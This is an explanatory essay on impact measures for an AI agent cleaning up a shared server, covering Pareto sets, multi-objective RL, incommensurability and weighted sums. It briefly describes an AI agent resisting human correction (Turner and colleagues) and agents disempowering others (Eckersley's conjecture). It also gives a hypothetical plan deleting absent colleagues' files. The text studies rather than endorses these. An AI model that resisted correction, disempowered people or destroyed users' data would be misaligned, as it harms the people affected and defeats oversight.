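Real indicators are seldom independent, and *Kernel-based skyline cardinality estimation* (2009) notes the same of real datasets in general. When indicators rise and fall together, fewer plans are Pareto-optimal. In the extreme case, where three of five indicators are exact copies of the other two, 7.5 plans are Pareto-optimal on average instead of 157. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) also found that the number of Pareto-optimal solutions falls as the correlation between objectives rises. In the survey behind *Identifying Properties of Real-World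 Optimisation Problems through a Questionnaire* (2020), 53% of the problems with several objectives had correlated objectives. Detecting these correlations may allow designers to drop some objectives.

But indicators can also compete, so less of one kind of impact tends to mean more of another. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) studies points whose k coordinates have a limited sum. The number of records among n points, meaning points that no earlier point dominates, then grows roughly as n^(1−1/k) instead of as a power of log n. A similar calculation for 1,000 plans with two such indicators gives about 55 Pareto-optimal plans, compared with 7.5 if the indicators were independent. Competition is probably common among plans for the same task, because an agent that avoids deleting files has to do something else with them.

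### A disaster can be Pareto-optimal

Suppose the agent finds another plan, W, that deletes the home directories of all colleagues who are on leave. W loses 40,000 files, but it doesn't interrupt the service, and it disturbs nobody for now because the owners are away. Its impact vector is (40,000, 0, 0). Plan A doesn't dominate W because it disturbs one user, and plans B and C don't because they interrupt the service. W is therefore Pareto-optimal, though its only advantage over A is that it disturbs one fewer user, and it would still be Pareto-optimal if it deleted 40 million files.

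The "users disturbed" column is badly designed, since the owners will be very disturbed when they return, but a better column wouldn't remove the general problem. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no available plan is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one. Any plan that is strictly best on one indicator is therefore Pareto-optimal however badly it scores on the others, so a Pareto-optimal plan can still have a high impact.

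Adding indicators makes this worse. In the random model with twenty indicators, on average at least 49 of the 50 plans with the highest total impact are Pareto-optimal. Dominance removes pointless damage, such as the ten extra files that D loses, but something else has to keep W away from the server.

### Computing the set for sequences of decisions

The server table lists only four plans, so we can compare them by hand. A policy in reinforcement learning specifies an action for every state the agent may reach. With ten states and four actions in each, there are about a million deterministic policies alone. Algorithms therefore need ways to find the Pareto set without listing every policy.

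The most common method is to sweep through weights. The designer gives each indicator a weight, adds up the weighted scores, and uses an ordinary solver to find the policy with the lowest total. If all the weights are positive, this policy is Pareto-optimal, because a policy that dominated it would have a lower total. The designer then changes the weights and repeats. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) calls such methods outer-loop algorithms. Each run gives only one point of the set, as *Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications* (2025) notes, and the number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. A grid with 100 values for each of n objectives has 100^n points, or a million for three objectives (Yang, Sun and colleagues, *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Even a complete sweep can miss Pareto-optimal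 plans, for reasons covered in the discussion of weighted sums.

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 present ways to reduce the repeated work. Yang and colleagues train a single policy for simulated robots that takes the weights as an input, so changing the weights doesn't require a new policy. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, train a small group of policies and route each case to the one that scores best under the current weights. The number of policies needed depends on how much the objectives conflict. One is enough if the objectives are aligned, and two are enough if the possible trade-offs lie on a straight line, but a curved line needs more. In a small simulated problem with a curved line, three policies left an average error of 0.186, and 21 reduced it to about 0.0001.

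An agent with a complete model of its environment can avoid the sweep. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) gives an algorithm that solves one weighted problem to get a first Pareto-optimal policy. The algorithm then evaluates every policy that differs from it in a single state (30 policies in the example with ten states and four actions). It discards the dominated ones, works out which edges and faces belong to the Pareto set, and repeats from each new corner until none is left. This works because the scores of all policies, including those that randomise, form a solid with flat faces. Each corner is the score of a policy that doesn't randomise, and the policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in one state. Luo and Pappas proved a similar result for long-run average costs.

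Another approach is to work backwards and keep a set of impact vectors for each state. Suppose the agent frees the 500 GB in two halves, and we count only files and hours. For each half it can delete files (60, 0), compress data (0, 3) or clear caches (65, 0.5). In the second half, deleting dominates clearing caches, so the algorithm keeps only (60, 0) and (0, 3) and never examines the three plans that end with clearing caches. It then adds the vector for each possible first action to each of these, which gives six vectors. Removing duplicates and dominated vectors leaves (120, 0), (60, 3) and (0, 6).

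Discarding a dominated ending is safe because the impacts add up, so a better ending always makes a better plan. Some indicators don't add up, such as the number of different users disturbed, because the ending may disturb someone whom the plan has already disturbed. The state would then have to include a record of who has been disturbed. Random outcomes also increase the computation. If an action can lead to five different states and the algorithm has kept 20 vectors for each, there are 3.2 million ways to pick one vector per state.

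Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, proved that this backward step also works for tasks that never end, as long as later impacts count for less. They also describe the mistake of assuming that one policy can achieve any combination of vectors that are achievable separately from different starting states. For example, in a task with two states, A and B, going left might always add one unit of the first impact and going right one unit of the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, always going left gives (10, 0) from either state, and always going right gives (0, 10). No policy gives (10, 0) from A and (0, 10) from B, because both starts can lead to the same state at the same time, where the policy would have to go left for one start and right for the other. Feinstein and colleagues avoid this mistake by keeping each policy's vectors for all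 starting states together.

Röpke and colleagues instead divide up the space of possible scores. Their algorithm first finds the best plan on each objective separately, which gives a box containing the entire Pareto set. It then picks a point at the edge of the unexplored region and uses a solver to look for a plan that beats this point on every objective. If the solver finds one, the algorithm adds it to the set and rules out all scores it dominates. It also rules out all scores that beat the plan on every objective, since the solver would otherwise have returned a plan with those scores. If the solver finds nothing, the algorithm rules out all scores that beat the point. It stops when no remaining gap is larger than a chosen tolerance. The method also finds plans that weighted sums miss. On the server, though, its first step would find plan W, because W disturbs the fewest users.

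Finding the Pareto-optimal plans can take many solver calls. If the range of each of k objectives is ten times the tolerance, the search takes at most 10^k − 9^k calls, which is 19 for two objectives, 271 for three, 40,951 for five and about 6.5 billion for ten. This is the worst case, but it is another reason to keep the list of indicators short.

### Random outcomes

The algorithms above mostly compare expected scores, which are averages over possible outcomes and can hide large risks. Suppose a new deletion script has a 1% chance of wiping 10,000 files and otherwise loses none, while plan A always loses 120. Their other effects are the same. The script loses 100 files on average, so it dominates plan A in expected scores, and an algorithm that stores only averages would discard plan A even though it is safer. *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI* (Mannion, Heintz and colleagues,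 2021) makes the same point with one action that always yields 1 and another that yields 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both average 1, so an agent that keeps only averages can't tell them apart.

Randomising on purpose has a similar effect. If the agent tosses a coin between A and B, its expected impact vector is (60, 3, 2.5). Feinstein and colleagues use an example like this to show that a randomised policy can be Pareto-optimal even when no deterministic policy has the same scores. But the coin toss also dominates a plan that is certain to score (70, 4, 3), even though the toss has a 50% chance of losing 120 files. Röpke and colleagues look for deterministic policies partly because randomised ones can dominate them and still lead to catastrophic outcomes.

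Whether averages are acceptable depends on how often the agent will do the job. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) distinguishes judging the average scores over many runs from judging each run by itself before averaging. In its example, the agent first receives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random and then chooses one of the same two rewards. A run's value is the lower of its two totals. An agent that remembers the first reward chooses the other one and gets 4 every time, while an agent that doesn't remember gets 4 only half of the time. The agent therefore has to keep measuring its rewards after training. For impacts, this means the indicators must remain measurable while the agent works.

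Cleaning up a shared disk is close to a one-off task, so good results in other runs don't make up for lost files. Adding the worst plausible loss as a separate indicator would make plan A Pareto-optimal again, since its 120 is far below the script's 10,000. But the extra indicator also increases the number of Pareto-optimal plans.

### Errors in the forecasts

The scores are also forecasts, which can be wrong. Suppose one plan dominates another, but on each indicator there is an independent 10% chance that the forecasts put the two in the wrong order. The probability that the forecasts get every comparison right, and so show the dominance, is 73% with three indicators, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. Errors therefore tend to add dominated plans to the list of those that appear Pareto-optimal.

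The opposite error is rarer but more harmful. If the agent forecasts that plan C will disturb three users when it would actually disturb nine, C appears to dominate B, and the agent discards B before anyone has looked at it. This is most likely when a plan's only advantage is on one indicator whose forecast is uncertain. Comparing many plans also introduces a bias, because the plans that look best on an indicator are disproportionately those whose impact the agent has underestimated.

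Röpke and colleagues partly allow for errors. If the solver later finds a plan in a region that the algorithm had ruled out, the algorithm replays its earlier steps. Yang and colleagues select the best recorded runs by dominance and warn that these are the best only within the dataset. For impact indicators, a simple precaution is to drop a plan only if another still dominates it after allowing for the likely error in each indicator. If the counts are exact, D is clearly worse than A on files lost. But if each count could be off by 10%, A might lose 132 files and D only 117, so D should be kept as an option until someone has checked the counts.

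## Why two low-impact plans often cannot be ranked

Even when the counts are exact, dominance leaves A (120, 0, 1), B (0, 6, 4) and C (0, 2, 9) unranked. Whether it is fair to expect a careful administrator to see which plan does the least harm overall depends on why the plans are unranked, because more work can remove some of the possible reasons but not others.

### Four reasons that are easy to confuse

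Lost files and hours of interruption have no common unit, but many options without a common unit are still easy to rank. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the problem of missing units back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers relates a square's diagonal to its side. The diagonal is still longer than the side. Similarly, plan W, which deletes 40,000 files while their owners are on leave, is plainly worse than A, although nobody can convert lost files into disturbed users. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, uses "incommensurable" only for the lack of a common unit and argues that this alone doesn't make a choice hard. For example, a lifetime achievement adds more to a life than a slice of apple pie, even if no common unit measures both.

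Ignorance is another reason. The 120 old files could be duplicates or the only record of an experiment, and opening them might show which. The administrator may also be unsure about the weights, perhaps because nobody has worked out how many lost files are as bad as an hour of interruption, even if there is a correct answer.

The people affected may also disagree. The owner of the old files prefers B, while a colleague with a deadline tonight prefers A. Each of them can easily rank the plans, and the only difficulty is combining their rankings.

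Finally, the plans may be incommensurable, which here means that neither is better and they are not equally good. Wang (2025, revised 2026) uses a thought experiment in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* to distinguish this from ignorance and disagreement. Suppose all ethics experts agree, with complete certainty, that several sets of weights are acceptable and that no single set is correct. They have nothing left to find out or negotiate, but they still can't rank two plans when those sets of weights order them differently.

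### The small-improvement argument

The most influential argument that such cases exist starts by making one of the options slightly better. Suppose the agent finds that ten of the old files have copies elsewhere, so that deleting them all would lose 110 files instead of 120. Call this plan A-plus (110, 0, 1). The argument then runs as follows:

1. A isn't better than B, and B isn't better than A.
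2. A-plus is better than A.
3. A-plus isn't better than B.
4. A and B therefore aren't equally good. If they were, anything better than A would also be better than B, which contradicts premise 3.
5. So A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

Premise 2 follows from dominance. Premises 1 and 3 are judgements, and they are plausible because a small change would break any equality between A and B. If disturbing one user is as bad as an hour of interruption, A and B are equally good only if an hour of interruption is exactly as bad as 13⅓ lost files. Saving one file would then make A better. But people who hesitate between A and B seldom feel that saving one file, or even ten, would settle the choice.

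Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, attributes the pattern to people pursuing several ends at once. Each end provides its own ranking of the options, but nothing determines how to weigh these rankings against each other. For example, an administrator wants to keep people's files and also to keep the server running. Saving ten more files serves the first aim better, but it doesn't settle how many files an hour of service is worth.

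More information might not help the administrator rank the plans. Chang supports this with a choice in which the chooser can hardly be mistaken. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and ask only which tastes better to you now. You might judge that neither does, and judge the same after someone improves the pie with whipped cream. It's hard to see what further information you could be missing.

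Choosing a plan for the server is less like this. The administrator has no special authority over how much the 120 files matter to their owner, so when they say "A-plus isn't better than B", they may only mean that they can't tell whether it is. The argument needs the stronger claim, that A-plus isn't better. Chang responds that we need only enough confidence to act on, and that the confidence required rises with the stakes. For example, you can be sure enough that you switched off the kitchen light not to go back and check. By that standard, an administrator might be entitled to premise 3 after reading the files and talking to their owner, but probably not from a file count alone.

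If the premises are true, no single impact score R can represent the comparison. If A and B had different scores, one would be better than the other, contrary to premise 1, so their scores must be equal. But A-plus is better than A, so it must have a lower R than A, and therefore a lower R than B. That would make A-plus better than B, contrary to premise 3. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, raises the same difficulty for machine learning in general. Training needs an objective function that returns one number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

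### Parity, vagueness, ignorance or several permissible rankings

Plan A could have many versions, each disturbing one user but losing a different number of files, from 0 to 40,000. The version that loses no files dominates B, and the version that loses 40,000 is clearly worse than B. Philosophers disagree about how the versions in between compare with B.

Chang thinks that the versions in the middle are "on a par" with B. Parity is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. When one option is better than another, the difference has a size and a direction. When they are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither option. The sorbet is tart and refreshing and the pie is sweet and comforting, so they differ in tastiness, but neither is tastier.

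Andersson and Herlitz report an argument of Chang's against the view that A and B can't be compared. The version of A that loses 40,000 files is clearly comparable with B, because it is worse. Suppose we then save one file at a time until only 120 are lost. On this argument, so small a change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so A must be comparable with B too. Critics suspect that this repeats the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Their suspicion seems justified, because by the same reasoning, saving one file can never turn a plan that is worse than B into one that isn't, and we could conclude that even the version that loses no files is worse than B.

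Broome's chapter *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* argues that "better than B" is vague, as "heap" and "redder than this orange" are. It can be made precise in many ways, which Broome calls sharpenings, and plan A is definitely better than plan B only if it is better on all of them. On each sharpening, A is better than B, worse than B or equally good, but no fact determines which sharpening is right.

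Broome used to support this view with the principle that if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample by the philosopher Luke Elson, who prefers any large country to any other country for a holiday and otherwise doesn't care about size. France is a borderline case of a large country. Ireland is definitely not large, so the principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, and therefore definitely large. China is definitely large, so the principle also implies that China is definitely better than France, and therefore that France is definitely not large.

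This doesn't refute another of Broome's arguments. Among the versions of A that we can't rank against B, the one that loses 110 files should have a stronger claim to be better than B than the one that loses 130. Vagueness explains this, since the 110-file version is better than B on more sharpenings. If both versions are just on a par with B, their claims seem equally strong, although Broome grants that a more elaborate theory could add degrees of parity.

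Chang's chapter in the same book objects that people can settle vague cases by decree, but not comparisons like the one between A and B. If it is unclear whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald, we can decide to call him bald, and no question remains. But if the company decrees that A is "better" than B, the owner of the files can still sensibly ask whether it is. This is a good objection to the view that only the word "better" is vague. It is weaker against the view that values themselves are vague, since a decree couldn't make them precise.

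A minority of philosophers hold that one plan is always better than, worse than, or exactly as good as another, and that when we can't rank two plans, we just don't know which relation holds. If they are right, an agent could assign a probability to each possible set of weights and compare the plans by their average score. That would give a complete ranking, and if A and B tied, saving ten files would break the tie. But if there is no correct set of weights, the averages are precise numbers for something that has no precise value.

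Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, start instead from the rankings a reasonable person is permitted to have. One plan is better than another if every permissible ranking places it higher. If some rank A higher and others rank B higher, the two are incommensurable. The larger the share of permissible rankings that favour A, the closer A comes to being better. This accounts for the 110-file version's stronger claim without appealing to vagueness, so Broome's point about degrees doesn't favour vagueness over this view.

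We may not have to decide between sharpenings and permissible rankings to choose a plan. Under both views, we collect the acceptable ways of weighing the indicators and check whether they all rank the plans the same way.

### An argument from population ethics

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues against giving an AI system a single utility function without relying on judgements about desserts or files. The argument comes from population ethics, which asks how good outcomes are when different people, or different numbers of people, exist in them. A theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius shows that no complete ranking of populations satisfies four attractive conditions. The conflict appears when we follow one population through a series of changes, with a number for how well each person's life goes:

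1. Start with a group of people who have excellent lives, at level 100.
2. Raise them all to 101 and add an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living, at level 1. This doesn't make things worse, because everyone in the original group gains and the new lives are worth living.
3. Put everyone at level 2 instead. The original group loses a great deal, but if the added group is large enough, this is at least as good, because it brings equality and a gain for far more people.
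4. Raise everyone to level 3. This is better, because everyone gains.

The population at the end should therefore be better than the one at the start. But the fourth condition is that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If we start with the population with excellent lives, it has to be both worse than the last one and at least as good as it, which is impossible if a function gives each outcome one number.

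Some philosophers give up the fourth condition and accept the Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a contested choice into a system that makes high-stakes decisions. Learning the function from human feedback doesn't help if the learned function still ranks every pair of outcomes.

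Eckersley's solution is to leave at least two of the four comparisons open. If the only open question were whether the population at the start is at least as good as the one at the end, the other three comparisons would settle it by implying that the last population is better. The alternative is to give the system probabilities for different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more.

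The theorem proves that the conditions conflict, not that two outcomes are incommensurable. Someone who confidently rejects one condition can still have a complete ranking. The version with probabilities also fits the view that a correct ranking exists but we don't know it. Leaving comparisons open also creates problems within population ethics. Hájek and Rabinowicz use their degrees of commensurability to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) argue in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* that avoiding it this way means accepting serious drawbacks.

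Cleaning up a disk doesn't bring anyone into existence, so none of this helps us compare A with B. It matters more for systems that help to allocate medical care, one of Eckersley's examples. Eckersley also suspects that aims such as freedom, knowledge and fairness conflict in similar ways, and researchers have already proved impossibility results about fairness. Eckersley ends the paper with an unproved conjecture that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their objectives will disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives.

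### A panel that disagrees

If some choices are hard in this way, an agent should be able to recognise them, but Wang argues that a Pareto set doesn't help it do so. Two plans can both be Pareto-optimal even when one is plainly better, as A is better than W, or when they are equally good. Wang's example of the second case is a shopper who is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, which would also be true if the shopper found them incommensurable. Distinguishing indifference from incommensurability requires information about the shopper's preferences, which the bundles don't contain.

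Applying weights, the usual next step, can't reveal the difference either, because a weighted sum always ranks one plan higher or produces a tie. Wang calls this the Identification Problem. Measuring how undecided the agent is doesn't solve it. An agent that would choose A half of the time might rate the plans as equally good, or might lack information. Records of human choices are ambiguous too. If administrators usually delete old files, they may prefer to, or they may have found the choice hard and picked something. A language model can label a choice as hard, but Wang finds no study showing that such models can distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones. In *Apples and oranges* (2025), McCay suggests a kind of Turing test for the same problem.

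Wang's own proposal builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare the permissible rankings to the members of a jury. The agent contains several scoring models with slightly different weights, each representing one acceptable way to trade off the objectives. If all the models score one plan higher than another, the agent prefers that plan. If they all score the two plans equally, the agent is indifferent. If their rankings differ, the choice is hard.

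For the server, we can express each model's weights in lost files. The table shows how many lost files an hour of interruption and a disturbed user are each equivalent to under three models, and the total for each plan.

| Model | One hour | One disturbed user | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 131 | 116 | 123 | B, C, A |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 130 | 148 | 126 | C, A, B |
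| 3 | 16 | 14 | 134 | 152 | 158 | A, B, C |

The panel's three models split over every pair of plans among A, B and C, so the agent should report a hard choice. A majority vote can't settle it, because two models rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. W costs 40,000 on every model, and all three rank it below A, B and C. The panel can therefore reject W, a disastrous plan that dominance leaves in the Pareto set.

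A-plus has impact scores of 121, 120 and 124 on the three models. B still scores lower on Model 1, so saving ten files doesn't settle the choice between A-plus and B, as premise 3 requires. But A-plus beats C on all three models. A and C were only just incommensurable on this panel, since saving eight more files under A would have tied them on Model 1.

The result depends heavily on which models are on the panel. With only one model, the agent ranks plans by a single weighted sum and never faces a hard choice. If the panel includes every possible set of positive weights, the models agree on which plan is better only when one dominates the other, and W is acceptable again because some model counts one disturbed user as worse than 40,000 lost files. The panel is useful only between these extremes, so someone has to decide which weights are reasonable. Wang describes the idea but doesn't test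 it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one model.

The panel also produces sharp cutoffs. Versions of A that lose fewer than 105 files beat B on every set of weights, and B beats versions that lose more than 138 on every set. If Broome is right, the edges of the zone between these cutoffs should be blurred. Two different plans will also almost never come out equally good, because a tie on one set of weights usually disappears on the next. The indifferent shopper's choice would therefore probably be classed as hard.

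A more serious difficulty is that a split panel looks the same whatever caused the split. The three models could represent three acceptable ways of weighing harm, three guesses at the one correct way, or the views of three colleagues who disagree. Wang insists that this proposal differs from robust optimisation, which assumes a correct set of weights and guards against not knowing it. But that difference depends on what the designers take the models to represent, and the scores can't show whether the designers are right. Still, when reasonable weights rank A and B differently, the agent often has enough reason to ask someone.

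Even an agent that recognises a hard choice can't resolve it as a person might. A person can think it over, come to care more about one of the values at stake, and so prefer one option. Wang doubts that current AI systems can revise their objectives this way, or that we should want them to.

### Losing five files by changing one's mind

An agent with an incomplete ranking can't always choose the best plan, because there may not be one. The usual substitute is to permit any plan unless an available alternative is better, a rule that Andersson and Herlitz credit to the economist Amartya Sen. On the server, this rule permits A, B and C. The main objection is that a series of permitted choices can lead to a bad result.

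Suppose the agent is about to carry out plan A on Monday but switches to B, which isn't worse. Before it starts compressing anything, colleagues save five more files in the folder of old files. Deleting the folder would now lose 125 files, so plan A has become A-minus (125, 0, 1). On Tuesday the agent compares B with A-minus. Each plan still scores better than the other on some indicator, so A-minus isn't worse than B, and the agent may switch again. If it does, it loses 125 files when it could have lost 120, with no benefit on any other indicator.

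An agent that minimises a single R can't finish with a plan whose R is higher than at the start, because it switches only if the new plan's R is at least as low as the old one's. With an incomplete ranking, the loss can grow without limit if the agent keeps switching between two plans and each new version of them is a little worse than the last.

Adding a tie-breaker can make matters worse. Suppose the agent chooses the faster plan whenever two plans are incommensurable. If A-minus is faster than B and B is faster than A, the tie-breaker requires the agent to switch from A to B and then from B to A-minus. Without the tie-breaker, these switches were only permitted. Andersson and Herlitz describe the same problem with fruit compared first by taste and then by weight.

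On Broome's account, one of the two switches is a mistake on every sharpening. Either A is better than B, so the first switch was a mistake, or B is better than A-minus, so the second was. In the panel, the switch from A to B is a mistake on Models 2 and 3, and the switch from B to A-minus is a mistake on Model 1, so neither is a mistake on every model. Broome takes this explanation as a reason to prefer vagueness to theories on which A is definitely not better than, worse than or equal to B, since those theories may imply that the agent did nothing wrong. But the explanation does little to prevent an agent from making both switches. Broome thinks that someone who has already made the first isn't bound to refuse the second, because the first may have been the mistake.

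One way to avoid the loss is to be resolute, which means that an agent that settled on B on Monday sticks to that plan and carries it out. But it is hard to say why the agent should stick to B on Tuesday if it has no reason to think B better than the alternative. Another way is to look ahead, so that an agent that expects to be tempted by A-minus on Tuesday stays with A on Monday. But it then rejects B, an acceptable plan, only because it doesn't trust its own later choice.

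The simplest protection is a rule that the agent never chooses a plan worse than one it has already rejected. After turning down A, it refuses A-minus and compresses the files. Software can follow this rule more easily than people can, since it can log every plan it has rejected. The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its history, so two agents with the same options on Tuesday may have to act differently because only one could have chosen A on Monday. As the log grows, it rules out more plans, and the agent may come to behave as if it had a complete ranking, acquired by accident.

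An agent that looks back can still miss improvements. If switching to B today would let it switch to A-plus tomorrow, an agent that compares only today's options may carry out A and lose ten more files than necessary. To avoid this, it has to forecast its future options, compare whole sequences of choices, and discard any sequence that another one beats.

The rule can also be too strict. If the compression fails on Tuesday, A-minus may be the least harmful way left to free the space, but the agent must refuse it because it could have chosen A the day before. If we relaxed the rule to count only rejected plans that are still available, the agent could choose A-minus, because A is no longer available on Tuesday. For the same reason, the relaxed rule would also permit the switch that lost the five files.

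## Adding the indicators up with weights

An agent that compares plans with a single set of weights doesn't need a log of rejected plans, because it can rank any two of them. It gives each plan p the total

R(p) = w₁v₁(p) + w₂v₂(p) + … + w_k v_k(p)

and chooses the plan with the lowest total. As before, v_i(p) is the plan's score on indicator i. The weight w_i sets how much one unit of that indicator counts. Among plans that do the same job, only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking, while μ separately sets how much the total counts against the task.

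Weighted totals are the default way to force a ranking. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) describes scalarisation, usually with weights, as the common practice for training language models on several objectives. A weighted total gives a complete and consistent ranking, so the agent can't move from A to A-minus through a series of switches. With positive weights, the agent also never picks a dominated plan. Whether A beats B doesn't depend on which other plans are on the list.

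A weighted sum also suits a learning agent, because reinforcement learning algorithms expect one number at each step. If every indicator adds up over the steps, so does the weighted sum, and an ordinary algorithm can minimise it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that no other kind of rule has this advantage. Suppose a rule ranks all policies by their expected scores on several rewards. If an ordinary reward, which depends only on the current state and action, produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards produces it too.

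### Three sets of weights, three plans

As with the panel of scoring models, which plan comes out best on the server depends on the weights. The table shows the totals for three sets of weights that differ more widely, given per lost file, per hour of interruption and per disturbed user.

| Weights (file / hour / user) | A | B | C | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 10 / 5 | 125 | 80 | 65 | C |
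| 0.1 / 10 / 5 | 17 | 80 | 65 | A |
| 1 / 1 / 10 | 130 | 46 | 92 | B |

All of these sets of weights are plausible. The second makes an hour of interruption as bad as 100 lost files, which is reasonable if the files are old logs, and the third makes it no worse than one lost file, which is reasonable if the interruption happens at night. Whoever sets the weights therefore chooses the plan, perhaps without looking at it. If we keep the weights for hours and users at 10 and 5, the choice switches from C to A when the weight of a file falls below 0.5, and few administrators could say whether the right weight is above or below 0.5.

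### Weights as probabilities

One way to give the weights a meaning is to treat them as probabilities of what people will turn out to want. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, work this out for an agent that has to start before it knows its true goal. At each step there is a probability p that a human reveals the goal, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as possible. Until then, the agent does best if it maximises this reward in each state s:

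(1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V_R(s)]

Here R is a possible goal, V_R(s) is how much the agent could still achieve from s if R were the true goal, and E averages over the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. The agent also discounts later steps more heavily, because the human may have revealed the goal by then. The first term rewards progress on the average goal, and the second rewards keeping the possible goals achievable, like the extra reward for future tasks described earlier.

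For the server, suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will need the old folder, and that each lost file then carries a penalty of 10 points. The expected penalty is 1 point per file, which is the weight in the first row of the table, so the agent moves the data. If the chance is 1%, the weight is 0.1 and the agent deletes the files. The agent's choice switches at 5%. This is better than picking weights by feel, because the company could check how often people ask for files from old folders. But somebody still has to compare different units, by deciding that losing a needed file is as bad as an hour of interruption, at 10 points each.

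Turner and colleagues used their model to evaluate attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in the agent's ability to collect other rewards. In two small grid worlds, they drew 1,000 random goals and scored each agent as if it learned the true goal after ten steps. In a world where the agent can push a box irreversibly into a corner, the agent with the penalty did better than an ordinary agent on 78% of the goals. In a world where the agent can bump into a person, it did better on only 49%, and the researchers are unsure why the results differ. When the true goal punished the side effect, the agent with the penalty did far better in both worlds, as one would expect, since its designers built it for such cases.

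The researchers concede that the probabilities of the goals are hard to specify in practice. They also warn that an agent that keeps its own options open may stop people from correcting it, in which case the human never reveals the goal.

### Weights for several people

A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a more general argument for weighted sums. Suppose each person in a group has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the person prefers gambles with higher expected utility, and suppose the group has one too. If the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

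In the main step of the proof, the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between two outcomes. Each person's expected utility is then halfway between their utilities for the two outcomes, and the group's expected utility must also be halfway between its utilities for them. The function that turns individual utilities into group utility therefore always takes midpoints to midpoints, so it can't curve and must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

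We could apply this to the server by replacing the people with the three indicators. The premise would then be that two gambles with the same average score on each indicator are equally good. That is hard to accept, because average scores can hide large risks, as with the deletion script. The premise is more plausible for people's utilities, because they can already include a dislike of risk, while a file count can't. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports adding up how bad the effects are for each person much more than it supports adding up raw counts.

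Even for people, the result depends on whether they agree on the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan in advance.

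No fixed weights lead the robot to follow that plan. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives Bob everything if Alice's share of the total weight is below a third, splits the cake if her share is between a third and two thirds, and gives Alice everything if it is above two thirds. Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal agent has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the agent has since observed. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become nine to one in Alice's favour. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, and splitting it scores 20. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the weights would never change, and Harsanyi's fixed sum would be correct.

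This difficulty doesn't arise if one program forecasts all the effects on the server, because there is only one set of beliefs. But suppose the agent used the forecasts of the people affected, and the owner of the old files badly misjudged how long compression would take. The agent would then protect the owner's files less for the rest of the job. That would be fair if the owner had agreed to bet on the forecast, but people who suffer side effects usually haven't.

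### Letting the table set the weights

If nobody can defend a particular set of weights, we might take them from the table. We divide each column by its largest value, so that every indicator lies between 0 and 1, and add up the results. The largest values among plans A, B and C are 120 files, 6 hours and 9 users. The totals are 1.11 for A, 1.44 for B and 1.33 for C, so we would choose A, which has the lowest total.

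This weighting counts an hour as 20 files and a disturbed user as about 13, although it looks neutral. Those rates come only from the worst score on each indicator, which happened to be 120 files, 6 hours and 9 disturbed users.

Suppose we add plan E, a badly written script that scores (120, 60, 9). All three other plans dominate it, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the largest number of hours to 60, so each hour now counts for a tenth of what it did before.

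| | A | B | C | E | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without E | 1.11 | 1.44 | 1.33 | – | A |
| With E | 1.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 | 3.00 | B |

The choice switches from A to B, although neither the plans nor what people care about has changed. This is an example of rank reversal, in which adding an option reverses the order of two others. It takes away one of the weighted sum's main advantages.

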